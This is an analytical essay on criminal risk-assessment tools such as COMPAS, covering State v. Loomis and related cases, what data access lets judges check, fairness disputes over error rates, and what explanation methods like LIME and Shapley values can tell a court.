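Bradley expected these cautions to help judges decide how much weight a score deserves, and wanted them updated as new research appeared. The *Harvard Law Review* doubted they would help. Its comment on the case, *State v. Loomis* (2017), notes that the cautions don't convey how serious the criticisms are. Judges are told that studies have "raised questions" about minority offenders, but not that one analysis had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high-risk label. Judges would also need to know that Northpointe disputed that analysis. The comment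 adds that judges face pressure to use the tools, and that people tend to anchor on a number even when the evidence for it is weak.

A judge who reads the five cautions next to an 8 on the COMPAS scale learns that the score might be wrong, but not whether it is more likely to be too high or too low for the defendant. The cautions are the same for every defendant, so they give her no reason to trust one person's score less than another's. There is also little sign that warnings change what judges do. Horne's file included a warning against using the scores to decide on prison, yet he cited them when he ruled out probation. This is only one case, but the court's remedy in that case was to prescribe more warnings.

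The cautions are probably more useful to defense lawyers. A lawyer who has never dealt with COMPAS can now build an argument from the short list of its weaknesses in the file. It is harder to find anyone to question about the tool. *Reply Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (Rosenberg, 2016) quotes a manual in which Wisconsin's corrections department reminds staff that their training did not cover how COMPAS weights its questions, and tells them to consult a supervisor if a court wants testimony on the subject. The rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing, so the state did not have to show that the method was reliable, which it would have to do for expert evidence at a trial.

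Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority but would have required sentencing judges to set out on the record "a meaningful process of reasoning" about a tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses. A general list in the file would not be enough, because the judge would have to connect the tool's weaknesses to the sentence. Abrahamson accepted that trial courts are short of time, but pointed out that such a record would give appeal courts something to review.

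Abrahamson's own account of the appeal raises doubts about whether trial judges could do it. The justices repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused, over her objection and without giving a reason. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. If seven justices with months of preparation didn't understand the tool, a county judge with a full list of hearings is unlikely to do better alone.

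Some of what Abrahamson wanted does not require access to the software, though. She cited a study in which a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. A judge who knew this would have reason to suspect that a high score added little to the criminal record the judge had already read.

### Useful but never determinative

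Bradley allowed judges to consider a score when they divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, or set the conditions of that supervision. Using scores for diversion seems hard to reconcile with the rule that they may not determine who goes to prison. Suppose two men with the same crime and the same record are both on the borderline between prison and probation, but one is rated low risk and the other high. If the judge diverts only the low-risk man, the score has determined that the other goes to prison, but if she treats them alike, the score has not helped her decide.

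Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in her concurrence that a judge may "consider" COMPAS, meaning weigh it with other factors, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. This distinction helps when a judge sentences on the score alone, but not in the borderline case where the score is one factor among many and decides the outcome. A judge could also comply merely by writing "considered" instead of "relied on."

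The majority has a better answer. Bradley cited scholars who hold that predictions of future crime should never lead to more punishment than an offender deserves for what he did. If the other factors must support the sentence by themselves, the high-risk man in the example gets no more than his crime and record already justify, and the score only spares the low-risk man some punishment. Throwing out the score isn't very attractive either, because judges would still make predictions, but without one of the few parts that researchers can test. Judges made predictions long before COMPAS, mostly from intuition, and in 2004 the Wisconsin court warned them against conclusions about human nature that merely seem right at the moment.

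This is a good defense of using low scores to keep people out of prison, but it does not cover Horne's decision, because he used a high score as a reason against probation.

### The same sentence anyway

The majority therefore relied heavily on the finding that the score had made no difference. Bradley concluded that Horne "essentially gave it little or no weight", citing the transcript and Horne's later statement that the sentence would have been the same without the score.

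Parts of the record support this. Horne discussed the crime and Loomis's history at length and COMPAS only briefly. Loomis's lawyer conceded at oral argument that he would not have challenged the sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. But Horne named the risk tools in the same sentence in which he ruled out probation. According to Rosenberg, the state had stopped arguing on appeal that Horne did not rely on the score, and the Court of Appeals thought that he had.

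Three years earlier, in *State v. Lamont L. Travis* (2013), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had been much less trusting of a judge's after-the-fact assurances. The sentencing judge had wrongly believed that the law required a minimum prison term, and later dismissed the mistake as harmless. The justices did not accept this. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Wisconsin Supreme Court: sentencing based on inaccurate information is not structural error* (2013) explains their reasoning that an appeal court is not bound by a judge's retrospective view and must concentrate on what happened at the sentencing. They also held that if the judge relied on inaccurate information, it does not matter that other information might have justified the same sentence. Rosenberg quoted these passages in his brief. Bradley cites *Travis* for the right to accurate information but never discusses what it says about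 after-the-fact assurances.

An important difference between the cases is that everyone agreed the judge in *Travis* had the law wrong, whereas nobody had shown that Loomis's scores were inaccurate. Under Wisconsin's usual test, as the state's Court of Appeals put it in *State v. Michael J. Wegge*, the defendant must prove both that the information was inaccurate and that the judge actually relied on it. Only then must the state prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the error was harmless. Loomis could not prove inaccuracy, largely because the secrecy he complained of kept him from seeing how the software had produced the scores. He therefore could not meet the test that might have given him a new hearing.

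Nobody can verify what a judge would have done without a score, so an appeal court can only test the judge's other reasons, which at sentencing may support a wide range of terms. Loomis faced up to seventeen and a half years on the two charges. His crime and record might have justified either four or six years in prison, so a score could have added two years without making the sentence unreasonable. Horne gave his assurance nearly seventeen months after the hearing, when his own decision was under challenge. An appeal court would have much better evidence if the judge wrote down a provisional sentence before opening the COMPAS report.

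Horne's assurance also hurt Loomis in the U.S. Supreme Court. The justices asked the federal government for its opinion, and the U.S. Solicitor General advised them not to take the case in the *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Solicitor General files amicus brief regarding COMPAS in Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2017), the government thought risk assessments raised new constitutional questions that might deserve the Court's attention in future, but considered this a poor case for answering them, partly because both Wisconsin courts had found that the sentence would have been the same without the risk assessment. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear the appeal on June 26, 2017. The refusal was not a ruling on the merits, so the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision remained law in Wisconsin but did not bind courts in other states.

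### Walls and the missing answers

Three days earlier, a Kansas court had ruled for a defendant who wanted to see how an assessment had rated him. John Keith Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, for which the normal sentence was probation. The only dispute was who would supervise him. Kansas law allowed the judge to assign him to community corrections, instead of the court's own officers, only if he scored as moderate risk or above on an assessment called the LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory-Revised), and he scored as high risk.

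Walls found this hard to believe. He had no history of violence and no drug or alcohol problem, and his previous offenses were all nonviolent misdemeanors. His lawyer asked for the completed assessment and received only the cover page, with numerical scores under general headings. The trial judge refused to release the rest. State law entitled the defense to "diagnostic reports", but the judge took this to mean medical reports, and a court officer had prepared the LSI-R.

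In *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals vacated the sentence and ordered a new hearing with access to the full LSI-R assessment. The assessment was part of the presentence report, which the law required the judge to share. The three appeal judges also found a violation of due process, because Walls had been unable to challenge the accuracy of information the trial judge had to rely on.

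| | Loomis | Walls |
|---|---|---|
| Decision in dispute | Prison sentence | Who supervises probation |
| Summary scores | Disclosed as bar charts | Disclosed on the cover page |
| Questions and answers | 21 disclosed | Withheld |
| Score for each answer | Not disclosed | Withheld |
| Weights and method of calculation | Withheld as a trade secret | Not requested |
| Outcome | Sentence upheld | Sentence vacated |

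From the start, Loomis had much of the information that Walls won on appeal. The main thing Walls gained that Loomis lacked was the score for each answer. If a tool simply adds up points, a defendant who sees those scores can tell which answers made him high risk and whether correcting one would change the result.

The rulings are compatible, but the courts differed on what a fair chance to challenge a score involves. Bradley had counted it in the state's favor that Loomis could see his final scores and argue against them. Walls could do the same with the numbers on his cover page, but the Kansas Court of Appeals did not think that was enough. The Kansas judges also could not treat the score as harmless, because the trial judge had no power to order community corrections without a rating of at least moderate risk.

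*Walls* is a limited precedent. The court did not designate the opinion for publication, so it does not bind other Kansas courts, and the judges did not mention *Loomis*. Walls had not asked for any proprietary material, and the court expressly excluded it from its order. The court therefore did not have to decide whether a defendant who has seen all his answers is also entitled to know how the software weighs them.

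## What access to the data lets a judge check

The case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State, suggests that seeing the answers behind a score is not always enough to challenge it.

In 2016 a parole board refused to release Rodríguez, although his record of rehabilitation was nearly perfect. Rebecca Wexler, a legal scholar, attributed the refusal to a high COMPAS score in a 2017 *New York Times* article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Rodríguez found a mistake in one of his answers, but the company behind COMPAS kept the weights secret, so he could not show how much the mistake had raised his score. The faulty score was still in his file when he returned to the board in 2017. He eventually won parole by arguing that he should be released despite the score.

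*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) concludes from his case that access to the inputs is not enough and that the scoring must be open too. Publishing the weights would have solved his problem, but the company could also have solved it by running the software again with the corrected answer. The board would then have known whether the score fell, and the weights could have remained secret.

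A judge with a COMPAS report would face the same difficulty as a parole board. She would also have other questions about the score, and answering them would require different kinds of data.

### Wrong entries

A judge needs the list of entries and the records behind them to check the case inputs. Mistakes in these records are common. In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) describe police officers who type up handwritten notes hours later and agencies whose databases do not match. In one survey, fewer than half of the responding state prosecutors regularly reported case outcomes to the criminal history files. An arrest can therefore stay on a person's record with no sign that the charge failed.

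A longer list of entries is also more likely to contain a mistake. Suppose each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Rudin and colleagues count 137 items in the full COMPAS questionnaire, so about 75% of people would have at least one mistake in theirs. The figure would be about 22% for the 25 items that Northpointe uses for general recidivism, and about 9% for the nine factors of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). A short list also gives a defense lawyer a realistic chance of checking every entry before the hearing.

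Errors can lower a score too. Rudin and colleagues cite a Californian with a long record who was released before trial after someone entered far too low a figure for his criminal history. He then murdered a bystander. The tool was simple and open, which makes a typing error easier to find but does not prevent it. In data from Broward County, Florida, they also found people with serious records who had the lowest possible COMPAS score, including a man with cocaine trafficking and felony battery on his record. According to Northpointe's documentation, only age and age at first arrest reduce a score, so the researchers suspect wrong or missing entries, but they could not confirm this because the entries are not public.

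A wrong entry is a judge's most straightforward reason to override a recommendation, but she can't use that reason until she has the corrected score. If the correction leaves a man's score at 5, the mistake is a reason to fix the file but not to override the recommendation.

### The reference group and the local population

A COMPAS label misleads if the reference group differs from the people who come before the court. A judge therefore needs to know who was in the reference group and, ideally, how their scores compare with those of local defendants. According to the defense's expert in *Loomis*, the judge did not know who was in the group.

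A court that keeps a list of past scores can easily check whether its defendants resemble the reference group. If they do, about 30% of them should fall in the top three deciles, 8 to 10. If half of them do, the reference group generally scored lower than local defendants, and "high risk" may describe a fairly ordinary defendant in this court. The judge would then have a reason to disregard the label and ask how often local people with that score reoffend.

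The judge needs validation data from her own area to answer that. *Response to the National Institute of Justice's Request for Input* (Bliss, Butler and colleagues, 2024), which computing researchers submitted to the US Justice Department's research agency, reports that rearrest rates for the same PSA score differ two- or threefold between jurisdictions. A released defendant with a score of 6 was twice as likely to be rearrested in San Francisco as in Kentucky or Kansas.

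An invented example shows why local reoffending rates matter. A tool flags 70% of the people who will reoffend and wrongly flags 30% of those who will not. Two counties use it, each with 1,000 defendants. In Alder County 40% of the defendants reoffend, and in Birch County 20% do.

| | Alder County | Birch County |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged among them (70%) | 280 | 140 |
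| People who do not reoffend | 600 | 800 |
| Flagged among them (30%) | 180 | 240 |
| Total flagged | 460 | 380 |
| Chance that a flagged person reoffends | 280 ÷ 460 = 61% | 140 ÷ 380 = 37% |
| Chance that an unflagged person reoffends | 120 ÷ 540 = 22% | 60 ÷ 620 = 10% |

The general formula, where *b* is the share of people who reoffend (the base rate), is:

chance that a flag is right = (0.7 × *b*) ÷ (0.7 × *b* + 0.3 × (1 − *b*))

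Flags are wrong more often in Birch County because it has more people who will not reoffend, so the tool can wrongly flag more people.

The usual summary figures would not show this difference. The tool classifies 700 of the 1,000 people correctly in each county, so a vendor could truthfully call it 70% accurate in both. The AUC, which measures only how well the tool ranks people, would also be the same. A judge who knew only these figures could not tell that a flag deserves much less weight in Birch County.

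With the local rates, the judge in Alder County could write:

> The tool flagged the defendant. In this county, about six in ten flagged defendants reoffended, compared with four in ten defendants overall. I give the flag considerable weight. Because of the flag and the two offenses he committed while on supervision last year, I am following the recommendation of close supervision.

In Birch County, a judge with a different defendant could write:

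> The tool flagged the defendant. In this county, more than six in ten people it flagged did not reoffend. The flag puts his risk above the local average of two in ten, but his last offense was five years ago and he has kept every appointment since. I do not follow the recommendation for close supervision.

A party could contest either decision by disputing the local figures or the weight the judge gave them.

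The example assumes that the tool makes errors at the same rate in both counties. These rates may differ, so each county would have to measure its own. Local figures are incomplete because they cover only people whom judges released. They also go out of date. Bliss and colleagues point out that a successful program to divert people from crime lowers their risk, so a tool based on older cases will overestimate it. They recommend repeated local audits, which California law already required every three years when they wrote.

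### What the tool counts as reoffending

Alder and Birch Counties could observe who reoffended, but real counties mostly observe arrests. Arrests are an imperfect record of crime because the police never hear about many crimes and arrest some people who have committed none. Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Due Process, and Criminal Sentencing*, note that the level of policing in a neighborhood can affect its residents' criminal records. The level of policing also affects the new arrests that a tool predicts, so two men who behave identically in different neighborhoods may have different chances of being arrested again.

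The outcome a tool predicts can also be too broad for the judge's decision. According to Bliss and colleagues, pretrial tools typically distinguish violent from nonviolent charges, but not felonies from misdemeanors. Federal bail law requires judges to consider the "nature and seriousness of the danger" that release would pose. In the New York study of COMPAS, just over half of the high-risk group had a new arrest, but a judge who fears a shooting cannot tell from that figure how many of the arrests were for shootings or similar violence.

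A judge can learn what outcome the tool predicts from one sentence of documentation. To learn how often people with a given score committed serious offenses, she needs validation results for each type of offense. The underlying records may be too poor to produce those results. Garrett and Rudin cite Virginia's sentencing commission, which noted in 2021 that 37% of assault cases lacked a description of the victim's injury and 68% of larceny cases lacked the value of the stolen items.

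A judge has reason to set a score aside if the outcome it predicts doesn't match the legal question. She might write that the score estimates the chance of any arrest within two years, whereas she has to decide whether the defendant would seriously endanger someone before his trial in four months. The same check can support a recommendation if local people with his score were often arrested for violent felonies. Bliss and colleagues want tools to give judges such figures directly, for example a 7% probability of rearrest for a violent felony. They cite an experiment in which mock jurors who saw labels such as "high risk" greatly overestimated the probabilities those labels represented.

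### Facts left out and facts counted twice

A risk score is an average for people with similar records, and the judge usually knows things about the defendant that the score leaves out. To use that knowledge well, she needs a list of the factors behind the score. COMPAS, for example, does not use the current charges to calculate its general and violent recidivism scores. Rudin and colleagues found a man in the Broward County data who was charged with kidnapping, had no earlier offenses and received the lowest possible score. A judge who did not know that COMPAS omits current charges might take his score as reassurance about the kidnapping.

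Facts the score leaves out are probably the best ground for an override, because the judge can accept everything the tool measured and still reach a different result. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) argue in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* that if the system ignores a legally relevant fact, the person affected should have a right to present it to whoever reviews the decision. The list of factors can show only that the fact was left out, so the judge needs ordinary evidence to decide whether it is true and how much it matters.

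Training data can also help a judge see when a defendant's record is unusual. If hardly any past cases resemble his, the tool is extrapolating from people with quite different records. Bliss and colleagues think the tool should report that its estimate is less certain in such cases. A judge could reasonably give such a score little weight even if the tool performs well overall.

A judge may also count a fact twice if the score already includes it. The judge in Alder County relied on both the flag and two offenses committed on supervision. If the tool had already counted those offenses, she used them twice. With the list of factors, she could instead have considered whether there was something about the offenses that the tool could not take into account, such as their seriousness. A PSA report makes this easy because it lists the result for each factor.

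Even specialists are unsure which facts count heavily in a COMPAS score. According to Northpointe's documentation, the formula is linear in age, so each extra year should lower the raw score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues tested this with the Broward County data and found that the lowest scores at each age, many of which belonged to people with no criminal history, did not lie on a straight line. They estimate that each year of age lowers the general recidivism score by 0.056 up to about 33, but by only 0.021 after 50. After they subtracted the estimated effect of age, the criminal history in their data explained surprisingly little of the rest of the score.

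The researchers describe the age formula as a conjecture, because they did not have people's answers about work, education and drug use, and only the company could confirm the result. If the formula is right, being 20 rather than 30 adds 0.56 points to a defendant's score, nearly three times the width of the eighth decile in the reference group described earlier. A judge who takes a high score as a sign of a long record may be responding mainly to the defendant's youth. Many judges treat youth as a reason for leniency, so a judge could count it in the defendant's favor without noticing that it had also raised his score.

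### Unequal errors in Broward County

To check whether a tool makes more mistakes about one group than another, a judge needs the scores, later outcomes and group membership of many people. The best-known dispute about risk scores centers on such records from Broward County. For *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, ProPublica reporters matched COMPAS scores with later arrests. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants.

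Northpointe replied with a different calculation and found that black and white defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates. A speaker on a University of Virginia law school panel called the company's standard "equal predictive accuracy" and the journalists' standard "error rate balance".

Both calculations can be correct at once. Suppose Alder and Birch, from the invented example, are two groups of defendants in the same court. The tool makes errors at the same rate in both groups, so it meets ProPublica's standard. But a flag is right 61% of the time for Alder and only 37% of the time for Birch, so the tool fails Northpointe's. If a developer adjusts the tool so that a flag is right 61% of the time for both groups, and it still catches 140 of the 200 Birch defendants who reoffend, it can wrongly flag only 90 of the 800 who do not, because 140 ÷ 230 is 61%. The tool then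 wrongly flags about 11% of Birch defendants who do not reoffend, compared with 30% for Alder, so it fails ProPublica's standard.

An imperfect tool that flags people in both groups cannot meet both standards when the groups have different base rates. In Broward County, black defendants had the higher rate of new arrests. Villasenor and Foggo note that ProPublica itself ran an article in December 2016 on researchers who considered such bias mathematically inevitable.

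ProPublica also claimed that black defendants received higher scores even after taking age, criminal record and sex into account. Rudin and colleagues got much the same result when they repeated the analysis, but they argue that it wrongly assumed that age affects the scores linearly. In their own models, adding race hardly improved the prediction of COMPAS scores, so they infer that the scores depend at most weakly on race. They also found that a model that used only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard, because the black defendants in the data tended to be younger.

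*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) concludes that ProPublica's findings "were not validated". That seems justified for the claim about race and the scores, but too sweeping for the error rates, because critics mostly dispute what the unequal rates prove. People still disagree about whether unequal rates make a tool unfair. More calculation will not settle this, because the answer depends on which kind of mistake the law should treat as most serious.

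The dispute could get this far because ProPublica published its data and code, which allowed critics to repeat its analysis and find faults in it. Nobody outside the company could check the COMPAS formula in the same way. Elsewhere, the records may be too incomplete for such an analysis. The Virginia commission found that 35% of its cases were missing the defendant's race and 45% were missing the gender.

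A judge can do less about unequal error rates than about a wrong entry in a defendant's data. She can hardly adjust a man's score because of his race. But if the tool often gives high scores to people of his race who do not go on to reoffend, she has a reason to look for other evidence before following its recommendation. The people who run the court also have a reason to ask whether to use the tool at all.

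### Undisclosed training data in Wales

In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the police could not check their facial recognition software for bias in this way, partly because the manufacturer would not reveal the training data. They had used the software live in Cardiff to compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged this in court. Public authorities in England and Wales must by law consider how their work affects people of different races and sexes, and Bridges argued that the police had not examined whether the software made more mistakes about some of these groups.

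The Court of Appeal agreed with him. It understood why the manufacturer wanted commercial confidentiality, but held that this did not release the police from their own duty. The police had not taken reasonable steps to check, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. An officer reviewed every match before the police acted on it, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for those steps. The court did not find that the software was biased.

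The user in *Bridges* was a police force, and the duty does not apply to judges when they decide cases. But a judge who has to explain a score is in a similar position if neither she nor the court's administration can find out how the tool performs for different groups. Under the ruling, the police might have met their duty without training data, by testing the finished software on enough faces of known people and counting the false matches in each group. Training data would have helped them explain why the software made more mistakes about some people, for instance because it had learned from too few faces like theirs.

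### Four forms of access

"Access to the data" can mean anything from a two-page description to a copy of every past case. The main forms answer different questions.

| Form of access | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Summary documentation | What does the tool count, what does it predict, and where did its data come from? | Whether the description is accurate |
| Validation report | How often did people with this score reoffend, and in which place and period? | Anything the researchers did not measure |
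| Raw records of past cases | Do the published results hold up, and do they differ for other groups or offenses? | Whether the entries about this defendant are correct |
| Running altered inputs | What would this defendant's score be if one entry changed? | Whether either score predicts his behavior well |

Summary documentation is the cheapest kind of disclosure, and Landau and colleagues think it could let people contest some decisions. In other cases, they expect challengers to need the code, the data and an expert. Rudin and colleagues' findings about age suggest that COMPAS does not work as its documentation describes, so a summary may not be enough.

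In *AI and Criminal Procedure Rights*, a submission by scholars of law, statistics and computer science, Garrett, Carriquiry and colleagues (2024) explain that an independent tester needs the formula to evaluate a tool, and the training and test data to repeat the developer's own evaluation. They add that a tool may be reliable in general but less so for particular populations, which a single overall figure can conceal. Raw records raise the strongest privacy objections, but independent researchers can test a tool without its owner publishing everything.

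Bliss and colleagues compare explainable AI with the American rules on credit reports. Explainable AI identifies the facts that most affected an output but need not reveal the system's internal logic. Similarly, consumers can see the information behind their credit score and have mistakes corrected, but they cannot question the scoring system. The researchers consider this too little when someone's liberty is at stake. Rodríguez had even less recourse, because he found the mistake but could not get a new score.

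Being able to rerun the tool with altered inputs would have filled that gap, and a vendor can allow this without publishing the formula. It suits a hearing well because each run gives a single number about the defendant. But with enough runs, a lawyer could work out the weights of a simple formula, so a vendor may insist on limiting the number of runs.

A rerun is useful only if the software is the same as before. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a lower score came from the corrected entry or from a new version of the tool. Villasenor and Foggo therefore propose that agencies preserve a snapshot of every assessment, containing the facts about the defendant, any background data (such as a state's reoffending rate) and the algorithm itself. Anyone with access could then reproduce the original score or try different entries. Landau and colleagues likewise call for version control, so that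 the same inputs still produce the same output when somebody challenges the decision, which can be much later. The trial judge heard Loomis's challenge more than a year after his sentence.

The snapshot is small enough to store easily. Villasenor and Foggo calculate that a hundred pieces of information at 40 bytes each take up 4,000 bytes. The algorithm needs more space, but not much. They suggest attaching the snapshot to the presentence report as a digital appendix, encrypted if the vendor is worried about revealing its secrets. They were concerned with tools that keep learning, which they believed were not yet in widespread use for criminal risk assessment, but a developer who revises a fixed list of weights creates the same problem.

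### Who does the analysis

Opponents of wider access object that judges cannot analyze datasets, and they are largely right. Few judges have the training, and none could examine thousands of records between two bail hearings. Disclosing more material can even make matters worse, because a company can hand over tens of thousands of lines of code and still explain almost nothing.

The usual reply is that experts and parties can do the checking and the judge can assess their conclusions, as she does with other technical evidence. Garrett and Rudin give an example from New York City, where the medical examiner's office used its own software to interpret mixtures of DNA. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the office to disclose the source code. Concerns about the software's accuracy emerged, and the office stopped using it. The judge did not have to find the faults herself, and disclosure in one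 defendant's case protected people in later ones.

This reply works much better for defendants who have money. Garrett and Rudin note that courts sometimes refuse to pay for an expert when a defendant cannot afford one. Confidential access is expensive too. Villasenor and Foggo write that experts in patent cases may have to read code on an offline computer at the other side's law firm. They suggest that civil rights organizations could pay for such challenges, since a successful one would help everyone the tool has scored. But few defendants will have an organization's support, and most cases will go ahead without any expert.

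Local reoffending rates, the outcome the tool predicts and its error rates for different groups are the same in every case, so a court administration could commission an independent study of them instead of relying on defendants to pay for the statistical checks. It could give judges and lawyers a short summary and keep the records available for anyone who wants to dispute the findings. Wrong entries, missing facts and double counting vary from case to case, but a lawyer can look for them without using statistics if the report lists the entries and factors.

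Experts may still disagree, as they did for years over Broward County. A judge would struggle to decide whether COMPAS scores fall with age in a straight line. But when two experts agree on the figures and disagree about whether unequal error rates are acceptable, the question is a legal one, which the judge is better placed to answer than they are.

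## What explanation methods can and cannot tell a judge

A judge may have accurate entries and good local figures and still not know why the tool gave one man a higher score than another. Explanation methods are meant to show her why. A *global* explanation describes how a system works in general, and a *local* one describes why it produced a particular output. Some writers also use "global" to cover an organization's design choices and its reasons for using the system. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025), a study based on interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation and design, follows EU guidelines in using this broader definition.

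### One score, worked in full

Imagine a bail tool that estimates the chance of a new arrest before trial from only two facts:

log-odds = −2 + 0.4 × prior arrests + 0.8 if under 25

Log-odds are a scale on which the effects of different facts can simply be added up. Zero means an even chance, and a negative number means less than that. To turn log-odds into a probability, the tool uses this formula:

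probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds))

A 23-year-old with three prior arrests gets −2 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 0, which is 50%. With two prior arrests he would get −0.4, or about 40%. A 30-year-old with three prior arrests gets −0.8, or 31%. The county recommends close supervision for anyone above 45%, so the tool recommends it for the 23-year-old with three prior arrests.

The formula is a complete global explanation of this tool, and the sum with his facts in it is a complete local one. Dividing both weights by 0.4 turns the formula into a points scale, with one point for each prior arrest and two for being under 25:

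| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a new arrest | 12% | 17% | 23% | 31% | 40% | 50% | 60% |

He has five points. The scale makes it obvious that being under 25 counts as much as two prior arrests, and a judge can use that in her reasons:

> The tool estimates a 50% chance of a new arrest. It adds as much to that estimate for the defendant's youth as for two prior arrests. I do not treat his age as a reason for stricter conditions. An older man with the same record would get 31%, and the county would not recommend close supervision for him. I therefore do not follow the recommendation for close supervision.

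The prosecution could reply that the public faces the same danger whatever its cause, and that 31% is the estimate for an older man, not for this one. It can make these serious arguments because the judge has explained how she treated his age.

Real points scales work the same way. Garrett and Rudin reproduce the one New Mexico used for new criminal activity, which has a maximum of 13 points. A pending charge adds three points, while a prior sentence of incarceration and being 22 or younger add two each, so the 23-year-old would get nothing for his age there. The current charge does not count, which Garrett and Rudin think may surprise judges.

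### Attributing the score to facts

If the vendor keeps the formula secret but lets an expert enter facts and read the results, the expert can use a post-hoc method, which builds an approximate account of the model from its outputs. The most familiar kind, *feature attribution*, gives each fact a number that represents its contribution to the output.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) creates fictional people who resemble the defendant, runs them through the tool and fits a simple linear formula to the results. A real run would use many random variations, but this example uses six. The expert enters two, three and four prior arrests, first for someone under 25 and then for someone older. The tool returns 40%, 50% and 60% for the younger people and 23%, 31% and 40% for the older ones. The best-fitting linear formula adds about 9 percentage points for each arrest and about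 19 for being under 25.

For all six people, this formula comes within one percentage point of the tool's figure. It fails for people who are less like the defendant. For a 23-year-old with ten prior arrests, it gives 114%, which is impossible, while the tool gives 94%. A judge could say in her reasons that one more or one fewer arrest changes this man's estimate by about nine points, but she couldn't use that figure to describe the tool's estimates for defendants in general.

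Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among the players. Here they divide the difference between the defendant's score and the average score in a comparison group among the facts about him. The method adds these facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. The order doesn't matter for this tool because its log-odds are a simple sum, but the choice of comparison group matters a great deal. In the table below, a quarter of each invented group is under 25, but people in jail have more prior arrests on average.

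| Log-odds | Compared with all defendants (average of 1 prior arrest) | Compared with people in jail (average of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Group average | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Effect of his three arrests | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Effect of being under 25 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| His score | 0 | 0 |

The defendant's arrests are the main reason for his score when he is compared with all defendants, but his age is the main reason when he is compared with people in jail. If the judge wrote that the score was "mainly due to his record", she would be adopting an analyst's choice of comparison group, perhaps without knowing that anyone had made one. She can use Shapley values only if she also states the comparison group.

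### Counterfactuals and rules

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change in the facts that would have led to a different result. This man would have avoided the recommendation if he had had two prior arrests instead of three, or if he had been 25 or older. Both explanations are true, but a vendor that supplies only the first draws attention to his record and away from his age.

Researchers have mostly used counterfactuals for *recourse*, or advice on how to get a better result next time, such as paying off debts before reapplying for a loan. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) contrasts recourse with contestability, where the person argues that the decision is wrong as it stands. Recourse is of little use to a defendant, who cannot undo an arrest. The counterfactual about arrests still helps his lawyer, because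 it shows that correcting a single wrong entry would remove the recommendation. The judge could write that she checked all three arrests because the recommendation depended on each of them.

Other methods look for rules. Anchors, for example, searches for conditions under which the result almost never changes. For this man it could report "under 25, with at least three prior arrests", because everyone who meets both conditions is above 45%. Such a rule is easy to put into a judgment and easy for a lawyer to test. However, it reads like a legal rule although no legislature wrote it, so the judge would still have to explain why those two facts justify close supervision.

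### Past cases and arguments

*Example-based explanations* point to other cases. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, describe several types. For the invented tool, a factual example would be a 22-year-old with three prior arrests for whom the tool also recommended supervision. A counterfactual example would be a 23-year-old with two prior arrests for whom it did not. A semi-factual example, such as a 19-year-old with three prior arrests who received the same recommendation, shows which differences have no effect.

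Lawyers find this way of reasoning familiar because they argue from precedents, but a case in the training data is not a precedent. It records whether the police arrested someone again, and no court has held that the next person like him should be treated the same way. One 22-year-old's rearrest is hardly a reason to supervise this defendant. Results for several hundred such people would be much better evidence, but they would be validation data rather than an explanation.

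*Argument-based explanations* set out the arguments on each side and record which ones attack which. In the basic version, an argument stands only if every argument that attacks it fails. Suppose the prosecution asks for close supervision because of the 50% estimate. The defense replies that one of the arrests belongs to another man with the same name, which would lower the estimate to 40%. The prosecution answers that the fingerprints match. If the defense has no answer to the fingerprints, its argument fails and the prosecution's request stands.

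Prajescu and Confalonieri consider this approach the best suited to law because it allows for objections and exceptions. One of their examples suggests that it needs careful checking. A blogger has quoted from a new book, and they conclude that the publisher wins its copyright claim. But the blogger's argument that he named the book and its author attacks that claim, and no argument attacks his, so the publisher's claim fails under the rule above. The blogger's claim that he obeyed the law also fails, because the publisher argues that his article discouraged people from buying the book. He replies that he had no commercial goals, but the publisher defeats that reply by pointing to the ads on his blog. Since both claims fail, the arguments do not settle the case.

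Laying out the arguments means a lawyer could find this mistake without knowing anything about software. But the method explains the legal decision, not the score. A statistical tool does not produce arguments, so someone would have to write them.

### Wrong, conflicting and misleading explanations

Garrett and Rudin wrote in 2024 that post-hoc explanations can often be wrong and that different methods regularly disagree. They added that the explanations tend to fail in cases close to the cut-off, where people need them most. In image recognition, methods that highlight the important pixels often produce the same picture whether the system was right or wrong.

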